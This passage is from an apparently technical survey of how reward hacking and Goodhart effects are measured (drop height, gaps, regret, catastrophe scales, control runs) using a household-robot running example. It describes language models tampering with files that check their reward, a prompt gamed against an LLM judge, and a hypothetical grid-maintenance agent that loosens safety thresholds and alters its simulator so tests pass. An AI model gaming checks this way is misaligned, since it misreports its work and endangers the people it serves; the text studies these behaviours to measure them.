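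These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues stress, not how likely training is to produce one. They call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict standard, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with human values. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Trained models tend towards simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so this tendency alone does not determine the likelihood. Comparing two reward functions also does not show whether a particular training run will search widely enough to find the state that the proxy overvalues.

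## Tracking the loss of true reward during training

To find out whether a training run reaches the situations in which its proxy fails, designers have to follow the run itself. They can do this in five steps:

1. Choose an axis of optimisation pressure, such as the number of training steps or the weakness of the regularisation.
2. Save the policy at several points along that axis.
3. Score each saved policy on both rewards and normalise the returns.
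4. Find the point where the true return peaks.
5. Subtract the true return at the end from the peak.

The result is the drop height, which Karwowski and colleagues introduced as the *normalised drop height* (NDH):

$$\text{NDH} = \max_{\lambda\in[0,1]} \bar J_0(\pi_\lambda) - \bar J_0(\pi_1).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure, $\pi_\lambda$ is the policy that results from training on the proxy at that pressure, and $\bar J_0$ is the normalised true return. For the household robot of the running example, the normalised returns are:

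| Checkpoint | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

The true return peaks at 0.80 and ends at 0.32, so the drop height is 0.48, almost half the difference in true return between the worst and best attainable robots. If the proxy returns had also fallen after checkpoint 3, the likely cause would be a fault in the training algorithm rather than in the proxy.

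The drop height depends on when the designers stop training and which checkpoints they save. If they had ended training at checkpoint 4, the drop height would be 0.20. If they had trained to the end but never saved checkpoint 3, they would have taken 0.60 for the peak and reported a drop height of 0.28. Saving more checkpoints helps them find the peak, although the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to chance.

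The procedure tolerates one kind of error in the true reward, a constant offset. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored a language model every 20 training steps with a stronger AI judge than the one used in training, and the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. If that judge had been too generous by the same amount every time, the measured fall would have been the same.

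The sign of the normalised drop height (NDH) is worth checking when comparing papers. The preprint by Karwowski and colleagues subtracts the peak true reward from the final true reward, which makes every drop negative, but then counts the cases with "NDH > 0". The published version corrects the definition in the main text but leaves the old one in the appendix.

### How often the true return falls

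Karwowski and colleagues measured drop heights in small simulated worlds, where a computer can work out the returns directly. They set the pressure in two ways. One is the bonus for randomness with weight $\alpha$, known as *maximal causal entropy*. The other, *Boltzmann rationality*, starts from $Q^\star(s,a)$, the expected proxy return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly ever after. The policy then chooses actions with probabilities

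$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q^\star(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

As with the bonus, a larger $\alpha$ means more random behaviour. With the bonus, action values account for the policy's future randomness, while the Boltzmann policy uses action values computed as if no later choice will be random. In both cases the pressure is $\lambda = e^{-\alpha}$. Each point on a curve therefore represents a separately computed policy, not a stage in a single learning run.

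The worlds included square grids with exits in two corners, grids with a cliff that the agent may slip into, worlds with random transitions between 2 to 512 states, and branching trees. For each world, the researchers drew two reward functions at random. They used one as the true reward $R_0$ and mixed in growing amounts of the other to make ten proxies:

$$R_t = (1-t)R_0 + tR_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

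Two random rewards in a large world are almost unrelated, so the proxies ranged from nearly perfect to nearly useless. With ten proxies per run and two ways of setting the pressure, the experiment produced 30,400 curves. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of them.

That figure depends on the mixture of proxies used. Designers don't choose proxies at random, and a reader of Karwowski and colleagues' blog post summarising the paper called random selection "an extremely dubious assumption". Most of the drops were also small, and their frequency fell roughly exponentially with size.

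In follow-up experiments, Karwowski and colleagues varied one property at a time. Proxies further from the true reward produced larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.29, so distance accounted for about 8% of the variation. More distant proxies also tended to peak earlier (a correlation of −0.34). The number of states made no significant difference. The number of actions had a statistically significant but very small effect, with a correlation of −0.06 that explains less than half a percent of the variation, though the researchers describe it as surprisingly significant. None of the properties they measured is a good predictor of how far the true return will fall in a given case.

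### Why the true return turns down

The visit counts that policies can achieve form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The return for each reward increases fastest in a fixed direction. Karwowski and colleagues treat training on the proxy as a path through this solid that always follows the available direction in which proxy return increases fastest.

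In the example of the robot that cleans one room a day, the true reward is 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. The proxy swaps the values for the bedroom and the kitchen. The directions of the two rewards are 60° apart. A policy is the share of days that the robot spends on each room, and the possible policies form a triangle.

| Point on the walk | Attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy return per day | True return per day | Normalised true return |
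|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (random choice) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| End | 0, 1, 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

At the start, the robot can move in the proxy's direction, taking days from the attic and giving them to the bedroom. The true return also rises, as it always does at first when the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90° apart. Then the attic's share reaches zero and the walk hits the edge of the triangle. The proxy return can now rise further only if the robot moves along the edge, taking days from the kitchen instead. The owner values the kitchen more than the bedroom, so the true return falls, with a drop height of 0.17.

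In larger worlds the walk hits one face after another and changes direction each time. The true return can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the line perpendicular to the face. For the robot, these angles are 60° and 30°. When the angle between the rewards is small, few faces meet this condition. Karwowski and colleagues also proved that the proxy return gained per unit of movement never increases along the walk. The walk therefore bends further and further from the proxy's direction, which makes a drop in true return more likely as pressure increases.

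The size of the drop depends on the route as well as on the rewards. If the robot follows the randomness bonus instead of the steepest route, it starts giving up days in the kitchen before it has given up the attic. Its true return then peaks at 2.15 instead of 2.33, and the drop height is only 0.08, although the start and end are the same. Drop heights from two training methods are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same proxy in the same world. The reader of the blog post who objected to random selection also doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles this walk. If it doesn't, the geometry may not explain the drops seen in language models.

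### Stopping before the drop

The geometry suggests a way to avoid drops without observing the true reward. Suppose the designers believe that the true reward's direction lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. At each step, they measure the angle $\varphi$ between the direction in which the policy is moving and the proxy's own direction. Once $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°, some reward that the designers consider possible has started to fall, and they stop. In terms of returns, they stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

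$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert.$$

Here $J_1$ is the proxy return and $\eta_i$ is the list of visit counts of policy $\pi_i$. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of movement. On the right, $\lVert M R_1 \rVert$ is the fastest rate at which the proxy return could rise if no face blocked the movement. Karwowski and colleagues proved that, if the rate on the left only declines, this stopping point gives the best guaranteed true return of any point on the route.

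For the cleaning robot with $\theta$ = 60°, the rule lets training continue through the first stretch, where $\varphi$ is 0°. Along the edge $\varphi$ is 60°, so the sum is 120° and training stops exactly at the peak of the true return. A second owner might value the attic at 2, the bedroom at 3 and the kitchen at 1. This owner's reward is also 60° from the proxy, but the true return would have kept rising along the edge from 2.33 to the maximum of 3. Training stops at the same place, so the second owner misses a third of the attainable range, and it is impossible to tell from the proxy which owner the robot has.

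In the experiments, the rule removed every drop. It also gave up a lot of true reward:

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids with two exits | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover both ways of setting the pressure, and the choice between them made little difference. Results varied widely between runs. Some lost all their true reward, and a few gained more than 60% by stopping early.

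These averages include the four-fifths of curves that had no drop to prevent. For the rest, the researchers fitted a line in which the loss from stopping equals 0.388 minus 1.863 times the drop height. The line crosses zero at a drop height of about 0.21, so on average early stopping increased true reward only for drops larger than that. Small drops were much more common than large ones, so the rule probably lost more true reward than it preserved in most cases. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it only where avoiding a drop is essential.

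The guarantee also requires the true reward to lie within the assumed angle $\theta$. If it doesn't, the drop can be as bad as with no rule. In a comment on the blog post by Karwowski and colleagues, John Wentworth objected that this is the usual situation. When the British offered a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and from then on the bounty did not even roughly track what the British wanted. On this view, Goodhart's law is about proxies that break down completely in new circumstances, so a theorem about proxies that are approximately right does not address it.

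One of the paper's authors replied that the angle counts all states and actions equally, including those that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches. Two rewards that agree only on ordinary behaviour are therefore far apart by this measure, and the snake bounty was far from its purpose from the start. This answers the objection to the theorem but leaves designers with the harder problem of choosing $\theta$, which requires knowing how well the proxy matches their wishes in situations nobody has yet seen.

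Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the stopping point as a signal to learn more about the true reward, for instance from expert judgements. The designers would then correct the proxy, reduce the angle $\theta$ and resume training. The researchers proved that this cycle ends at the best policy if the new information keeps shrinking $\theta$ towards zero, but they reported no experiment with it.

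### Four other measures of the same curve

Drop height uses only two points on the curve, but Karwowski and colleagues define four measures in an appendix that use the whole curve. Here $f(\lambda)$ is the normalised true return at pressure $\lambda$, and $\lambda^\star$ is the pressure at the peak. The four formulas are the same in the preprint and the published version, and each has a problem.

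*Simple integration* multiplies the area under the curve before the peak by the area after it:

$$\text{SI} = \int_0^{\lambda^\star} f(\lambda)\,d\lambda \;\times\; \int_{\lambda^\star}^1 f(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

Suppose the true return climbs steadily from 0 to 1 by the middle of the pressure range. If it then falls steadily back to 0, the product is 0.06. If it falls steadily to only 0.9, the product is 0.12. If it never falls because the peak comes at the very end, the second area is 0, and so is the product. Neither a high nor a low product, as the formula is printed, therefore indicates a severe drop.

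*Weighted correlation-anticorrelation* uses $\rho_0$, the correlation between pressure and true return before the peak, and $\rho_1$, the same correlation after it:

$$\text{CACW} = -\max(\rho_0,0)\,\max(\rho_1,0)\sqrt{\lambda^\star(1-\lambda^\star)}.$$

After the peak the return normally falls as pressure rises, so $\rho_1$ is negative, its maximum with 0 is 0, and the whole measure is 0 in exactly the cases it should detect. The second "max" was probably meant to be "min", which would also explain the minus sign in front. The *regression angle* fits a straight line to each side of the peak and multiplies the angles of the two lines, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$:

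$$\text{LR} = -\beta_0^+\,\beta_1^+.$$

If the plus signs mean that negative values count as 0, as they usually do, this formula has the same fault and the same likely fix.

*Relative weighted integration* compares the curve with $f_0(\lambda)$, the true return of a policy trained on the true reward at the same pressure:

$$\text{RWI} = \left((1-\lambda^\star)\int_0^{\lambda^\star} |f-f_0|\,d\lambda\right)\left(\frac{1}{1-\lambda^\star}\int_{\lambda^\star}^1 |f-f_0|\,d\lambda\right).$$

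The two factors of $1-\lambda^\star$ cancel, so the formula contains no weighting. The first factor may have been meant to be $1/\lambda^\star$, which would turn both integrals into averages, but this is unclear from the text. The measure also requires a second set of policies trained on the true reward, and designers who need a proxy usually cannot train these policies.

The repaired measures still respond to different features of a curve. If the household robot's five checkpoints are evenly spaced from pressure 0 to pressure 1, the repaired correlation measure is 0.50. It would still be 0.50 if the true return had fallen in a straight line from 0.80 to 0.79, because a correlation reflects how steadily the return falls, not how far. The regression angle does reflect the size of the fall. After the peak, the fitted line slopes down at 44° in the first case and 1° in the second.

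Karwowski and colleagues nevertheless found that all five measures correlate strongly, and concluded that a single quantitative score makes sense. They chose drop height because it is the simplest. A measure that is 0 for nearly every falling curve could hardly correlate with anything, so their code presumably used correct versions of the formulas. They report a dataset of 40,000 environments, but the groups they list add up to 4,000. Ten proxies per environment might explain the difference.

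Two features of the comparison weaken the conclusion. The researchers included only curves where the drop occurs at a pressure above 0.3, to avoid what they call adversarial examples. But the measures should disagree most on early drops, because an early peak shrinks the square root in the correlation measure and the first area in simple integration, while drop height ignores the position of the peak. The researchers also validated the measures by eye, confirming that curves that looked like strong cases of Goodhart's law got high scores. This shows that the measures match the researchers' idea of a rise followed by a fall, but it doesn't test whether a higher score means a worse outcome for the person the system is supposed to serve.

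### What drop height misses

Drop height can understate how bad a proxy is when the proxy never improves the true return, because the return can fall no further than from its peak to the worst attainable value. Suppose one robot starts at a normalised true return of 0.20 and training on its proxy lowers this steadily to 0, the worst attainable value, for a drop height of 0.20. Another robot climbs to 0.95 and ends at 0.70, for a drop height of 0.25. Drop height ranks the second proxy as worse, although it produced a much better robot.

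Drop height also misses exploits that leave the true return flat. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong Goodhart by how proxy and goal correlate only among the options with the highest proxy scores. The correlation is near zero in the weak form and negative in the strong form. A fall in true return is a sign of the strong form. In the weak form, the proxy return can rise indefinitely while the true return stays the same, so the drop height is 0.

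*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in one experiment. Language models had to combine given numbers into a target number, and could earn the proxy reward either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files that define and check it. The researchers calculated the true reward exactly by checking the arithmetic against the original puzzle. The true reward levelled off in some models as the cheating began, and fell in others as they abandoned correct solutions. Drop height would detect the cheating only in the second group.

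In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero. The model had learned to write until it reached the length limit, which usually cut off the answer. In a separate test, the share of questions it answered in the required form fell from 90% to 11%, and the share it answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%.

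The true reward barely moved because it gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model gave many correct and many wrong answers, which nearly cancelled out, so the average was about 0.10. After training, it gave hardly any answers, and the average was about 0.03. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that is a fall of 0.03. If the true reward had simply counted correct answers, the fall would have been 0.43. The drop height for this model therefore depends almost entirely on how the true reward scores a missing answer.

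Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a "Regret Gap", the rise in proxy reward since the start of training minus the rise in true reward, converted to the proxy's scale. The gap ended at about 1.1, revealing a failure that would barely have shown up in drop height. But they fitted the conversion factor to the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards move together during that time. In this run the true reward was flat from the beginning, so they were fitting the factor almost entirely to noise.

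## Scoring the finished policy against reference values

Buyers of a trained system usually get the final policy without its training record, so they cannot calculate a drop height. They can still run the policy, measure its proxy and true returns, and compare these with each other or with an outside standard.

### Signed and absolute gaps

Wahi defines the signed gap of a policy as

$$g(\pi) = J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

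The final household robot has a proxy return of 90 and a true return of 16, so the raw gap is 90 − 16 = 74. This number has no meaning because the two returns are in different units. If the dust sensor used a unit ten times smaller, the proxy return would be 900 and the gap 884, for the same robot in the same home. With min-max normalisation, the gap is 0.90 − 0.32 = 0.58. Normalising can also reverse a trend. Between checkpoints 1 and 3, the raw gap grows from 0 to 10 while the normalised gap falls from −0.10 to −0.30, because the true return rises through more of its range than the proxy return does.

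The gap also depends on where each score has its zero. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a grid of 25 cells with four pieces of dirt and a bin. A robot can carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it. The proxy is a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. A robot trained only on the sensor covered two pieces of dirt, delivered nothing, and ended with a reading of 23, so its signed gap was 23. Osei also scored the same episode by the change in the sensor reading, which gave a gap of 2. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 20 cells that were clean before the robot did anything. (The two figures don't quite fit together, since a rise of 2 from 20 should end at 22.)

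A fixed offset between the proxy and the reference can make honest work look almost as bad as cheating. Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covers dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0.0 deliveries, while the policy that carries dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. Their signed gaps are therefore 24.0 and 20.3. Subtracting the 20 cells that were clean from the start reduces the gaps to 4.0 and 0.3, which describes the policies more fairly. Both scores then count pieces of dirt, and Osei proved that the gap in an episode is exactly the number of pieces the robot covered or was still carrying at the end.

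Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has grown since the starting policy, $g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$, which removes any constant offset but not a difference in units. In a worked example, a system chooses among five outputs, and both rewards run from 0 to 1. One proxy overrates an output that the system already produces half the time, so the gap is 0.44 before any optimisation. With a different proxy, the gap starts near zero and limited optimisation raises it to 0.19. The true reward also nearly doubles, from 0.31 to 0.60, so the policy improves while the gap grows.

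How far the gap can grow depends on how far the policy has moved. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width $M$, then

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}},$$

where $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With $M = 1$ and a divergence of 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 0.1. This is only an upper limit, and Wahi gives an example where the policy that moves further has the smaller gap. A system picks three outputs equally often, and the proxy overrates the second by 1. Moving most of the probability to the first output gives a divergence of 0.28 and shrinks the gap from 0.33 to 0.15. A slight shift towards the second output gives a divergence of only 0.013 and widens the gap to 0.40. All three outputs have a true reward of 0, so neither shift does any harm.

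Because the signed gap is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* therefore measures misalignment by the mean absolute gap,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho^\pi}\big[\,|R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a) - R_{\text{true}}(s,a)|\,\big],$$

where $\rho^\pi$ describes how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Suppose the household robot divides its time equally between the kitchen, where the proxy is 3 too high, and the hallway, where it is 3 too low. The signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 3. But the absolute gap still counts harmless differences in full, including constant offsets and potential shaping. It also ignores places that the policy never visits. A robot that parks itself in a corner where both rewards are 0 gets a perfect score.

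### A higher pass rate with no better work

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a business system that reviews contract clauses for compliance. One language model flags defective clauses and explains the defects. A second, the judge, compares each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. A third rewrites the first model's prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms, and the rewritten prompt made the first model wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at finding defects did not change.

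The judge's pass rate rose by 56.9 percentage points, while precision, the true measure, did not change. The two have no common scale, but a change of zero is still zero under any conversion factor, so the entire rise is growth in the gap. The drop height and any increase in regret would both be 0 here. The damage is that the team has a record of a large improvement that did not happen, and an automatic system would adopt the new prompt because of it.

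The percentages come from single runs on small test suites, with models from one family, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the system is internal. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case, or about 6 percentage points in a suite of 17, so a rise of 57 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. However, none of the suite sizes Wahi lists could produce both percentages, so the judge probably graded different numbers of explanations before and after. Precision is also an imperfect true reward here, because it measures whether the model finds defects and not how well it explains them.

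### Regret and what to divide it by

Regret leaves the proxy return out altogether. The best attainable robot has a true return of 50 and the final robot has 16, so its regret is 34. *Normalised regret* divides this by the attainable range:

$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} J_{\text{true}}(\pi') - J_{\text{true}}(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J_{\text{true}}(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J_{\text{true}}(\pi')}.$$

The result is 34/50 = 0.68, which is 1 minus the normalised true return. (The normalised signed gap has also grown by 0.68 since checkpoint 1, but that is a coincidence.)

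Other researchers use the same name for a different fraction. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI assistants handle ambiguous requests. An assistant earns 1 point for working out what the user meant and loses points for the length of its messages and for useless questions. The researchers measure regret against a planning program built for the benchmark, which may not be the best possible assistant. For each request, they divide the regret by the planner's gain over an assistant that answers immediately without asking anything. A score of 0 matches the planner, 1 matches the immediate answer, and anything above 1 is worse than asking nothing.

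The model K2Think V2 scored 8.75 on this scale. It found the user's meaning 74% of the time, slightly more often than DeepSeek V4 Flash in its reasoning mode (73%). But it produced so much text that its average reward was −4.24, compared with 0.61 for DeepSeek. Min-max normalisation could not have given a score above 1 and would not have shown that the model did worse than an assistant that asks nothing.

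Similarly, dividing the household robot's regret by the gain of the best robot over no robot gives 34/(50 − 20) = 1.13, compared with 0.68 if we divide by 50. Only with the first denominator does a value above 1 mean that the home would be better off without the robot. The choice of denominator can also change a ranking. In Ta and colleagues' results, GPT 4.1 has a slightly lower raw regret than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.337 against 0.340) but a higher normalised regret (0.582 against 0.563). Normalising each request separately gives more weight to requests where asking questions could gain little.

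### What it means to fall below each reference value

The table compares the final household robot, with its true return of 16, with six reference values.

| Reference value | True return | Final robot compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Best attainable policy | 50 | −34 |
| A chosen reference policy (here, checkpoint 3) | 40 | −24 |
| No robot | 20 | −4 |
| Random actions | 10 | +6 |
| A world unrelated to the owner's wishes | 5 | +11 |
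| Worst attainable policy | 0 | +16 |

Every imperfect policy has some regret because its return falls below the best attainable, so regret is useful for comparing robots but not for measuring harm. A robot with a true return of 45 has a regret of 5, even though it more than doubles the return the household had without it.

The worst attainable return serves mainly as the zero of a scale. Marklund and colleagues object that it represents a capable agent that is trying to do harm, whereas the main concern about misaligned AI is harm as a by-product of some other goal. For example, people who cut down a rainforest hurt the animals without meaning to, and the animals would fare worse if the harm were intended. A very low minimum can also make a poor policy look good. If a malicious robot could burn the house down, for a true return of −950, the attainable range would be 1,000 and the final robot's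 normalised regret would drop from 0.68 to 0.034 without any change in its behaviour.

Random actions are a common reference for scoring a policy, since a policy that does worse than random would have been better left untrained. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, cite a well-known 2015 paper that scored game-playing programs on a scale where random play is 0 and a human's score is 1. But random actions are harmless in some environments and destructive in others. Marklund and colleagues describe a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. They argue that doing great damage in such a setting takes competence, so random behaviour is useless but safe. Where random actions can wreck the environment, beating them doesn't show that a policy is good. The household robot scored 10 when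 it acted at random, and the home would have been worth 20 without it, so a gain of 6 over the random policy is weak evidence in the robot's favour.

A policy is beneficial if it scores above the value with no agent, which Marklund and colleagues call the *baseline value*, and harmful if it scores below. The final robot is 4 below it, so it has made the home worse, even though it improved on random actions. Their earlier paper applies this standard to a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The baseline there is the grid as its human operators would have run it. The agent's proxy rewards few outages and passing simulation tests. The agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both parts of the proxy would improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rose.

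The baseline value has to be estimated, because it describes what would have happened without the agent, and nobody observes that once the agent is in use. It may differ from the conditions when the agent arrived. If the residents had been about to give up tidying, the baseline might have been 12 instead of 20, and the same robot would count as a benefit. Comparing a policy with the baseline also doesn't distinguish small harms from large ones, because, as Marklund and colleagues point out, a robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline too.

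Designers can instead pick a reference policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. A score below the reference means that the new policy is worse than the reference, and how much that matters depends on which policy they picked. The final robot has lost 24 relative to checkpoint 3 but gained 6 relative to checkpoint 1. A policy can still do good if it scores below an excellent reference, and it can still do harm if it scores above a terrible one.

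### Grading harm between two reference values

To measure how bad a harmful policy is, Marklund and colleagues place a second reference value below the baseline. This is the *orthogonal value*, the expected true return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Write $V^{\emptyset}$ for the baseline value and $V^{\perp}$ for the orthogonal value. For any number $\eta$ from 0 to 1, performance $V$ is *η-catastrophic* if

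$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

The right-hand side is a point on the line between the two reference values. At $\eta = 0$ it is the baseline, and at $\eta = 1$ it is the orthogonal value. Moving the terms around gives

$$V^{\emptyset} - V \ge \eta\,(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}).$$

If the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, we can divide by the difference. The largest $\eta$ that satisfies the definition is then

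$$\eta_{\max} = \frac{V^{\emptyset} - V}{V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. For the final household robot it is (20 − 16)/(20 − 5) = 4/15, or about 0.27. The robot has undone roughly a quarter of the difference between a home that people look after and one whose contents bear no relation to the owner's wishes. Marklund and colleagues do not say how large $\eta$ must be before the word "catastrophic" fits in its everyday sense. Any policy below the baseline is η-catastrophic for some small $\eta$, including that of the robot with the vase.

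In their earlier paper, the lower reference value was what a highly capable agent would achieve by pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. They dropped this definition because it depends on what such an agent would do, which is far from obvious. The new definition replaces the agent with a random sequence of states. The sequence must be statistically independent of the true reward function and have the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

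They calculate both values in a grid of 48 by 48 cells whose edges wrap round. One cell is the best place to be and another is the worst, and both are located at random. The reward in cell $s$ is

$$r(s) = e^{-d_+^2/50} - e^{-d_-^2/50}.$$

Here $d_+$ is the number of steps from $s$ to the best cell and $d_-$ is the number to the worst, so each cell has little effect more than ten steps away. The world starts fairly close to the best cell to represent past human effort. To represent continuing effort, the world moves one step closer with probability 0.8 at each time step if there is no agent, and stays where it is with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.9.

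The baseline value is about 7.8. Staying in the starting state would earn about 4.1, and further human effort adds about 3.7. The orthogonal value is exactly 0 because a sequence of states independent of the two special cells is as likely to be near one as the other, so its gains and losses cancel on average.

With these numbers, an agent that froze the world in its starting state would have a return of 4.1 and an $\eta$ of 3.7/7.8, or about 0.47, even though it would destroy nothing. The scale treats preventing future progress the same as undoing past progress because the baseline includes both.

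No path through this grid would be a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues use the building game Minecraft to argue that the drop to the orthogonal value is serious. In their example, a player has spent a long time building a city, and the designer can then deploy an AI agent to help. The game world has a billion cells, each containing one of 440 types of block. In Python, the core of a program that makes all arrangements of blocks equally likely is only 12 symbols long, so the simplest distribution takes at most 12 symbols to describe. That is almost certainly too few to describe parks or elaborate buildings, so the city is gone under the simplest distribution. It is also too few to describe a city that the designer would detest, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but well above the worst case. Marklund and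 colleagues present this as an informal argument and do not prove that every such short program leads to a ruined city.

The argument depends on the programming language, because a program that is long in one language may be short in another. Someone could design a language in which the shortest program describes the designer's ideal city. The orthogonal value could then be close to the best attainable value. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological and expect all common languages to agree with Python. But they leave open whether there is any fundamental reason why simple distributions in common languages should be bad for people.

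The definition also depends on a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses the designer's uncertainty about the environment, its starting state and the true reward. The reward is uncertain because designers have not yet worked out how to write down what they want. Every value in the definition is an average over this prior, so strictly speaking $V$ describes a way of designing agents rather than one finished robot. Marklund and colleagues call their choice of prior for the starting state and the no-agent dynamics in the grid "quite arbitrary". If the prior made the reward certain, the independence requirement would always be met, since everything is statistically independent of a constant. Even the best possible sequence of states would then qualify, unless a simpler one existed.

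Outside toy worlds, the orthogonal value is a matter of judgement, and a small change in it can change $\eta$ a great deal. The household robot's $\eta$ would be 0.80 if the orthogonal value were 15 instead of 5, and 0.05 if it were −60. The robot's loss of 4 compared with having no robot would be the same in every case, so the loss is the safer figure to report first.

### The control run

A low true return may be the fault of the proxy or of poor training. To separate the two, researchers can do a control run, in which they train a second agent on the true reward with the same algorithm and the same budget. The regret then splits into two parts:

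$$J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{proxy-trained}} = (J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{control}}) + (J_{\text{control}} - J_{\text{proxy-trained}}).$$

The first part is the return lost in training even with the right reward, and the second is the additional loss caused by the proxy. Suppose the control run for the household robot reaches a true return of 42. Then 8 of the 34 points of regret come from training and 26 from the proxy, so the designers should fix the proxy. If the control run reaches only 18, the proxy accounts for 2 points and a better one would hardly help.

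In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) define a proxy as misspecified if the best policy for the proxy earns less true return than the best policy for the true reward. Training does not guarantee the best policy for either, so in four simulated tasks they trained a control agent on the true reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and used its return as a practical upper limit. Their main charts place a chosen reference policy at 0 and the control agent at 1, and cut off values outside −1 to 1.

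Such a scale is easy to read but sensitive to the distance between its two fixed points. If the return with no robot, 20, is set to 0 and a control run's return of 42 is set to 1, the final household robot's return of 16 becomes (16 − 20)/(42 − 20), or about −0.18. If the control run reaches only 22, the same robot scores −2, which the chart would show as −1, the same height as a policy ten times worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this problem by also publishing the unscaled returns.

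A control run requires a true reward that a computer can evaluate at every step of training, which in practice usually means a simulator. Even in a simulator, the true reward may be hard to learn from. In Osei's grid, a robot can cover dirt with a single action, but to deliver it, the robot must find the dirt, pick it up, reach the bin and drop it. An agent rewarded only for deliveries might rarely complete one by chance, so it could earn less true reward than an agent trained on a flawed but more informative proxy. The second part of the regret would then be negative, even though the proxy still didn't match what the owner wants.

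Osei did not train an agent on the true reward, but the hand-written honest policy can partly serve as a reference instead. After Osei added demonstrations of honest cleaning and a penalty for covering or abandoning dirt, the trained robot delivered two of the four pieces within 40 steps. The hand-written policy averaged 3.6 pieces in the same number of steps, though on other layouts. The time limit is therefore unlikely to explain most of the shortfall, which Osei attributes to the robot not yet having learned an efficient route.

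## Counting and grading exploits in single episodes

Drop heights, signed gaps and regret all require a true return, which is unavailable for much of what software agents do. If a coding agent rewrites a test so that its program passes, it earns the full proxy reward, but there is no obvious way to quantify how much worse this is than an honest failure. Researchers can still judge whether an exploit occurred. They define what counts as an exploit, label each episode, report the exploit rate, and grade the exploits they found. Their choices in these steps can change the reported rate several-fold.

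### What counts as an exploit

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly under the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. An agent that breaks a rule without improving its score is cheating only under AISI's definition.

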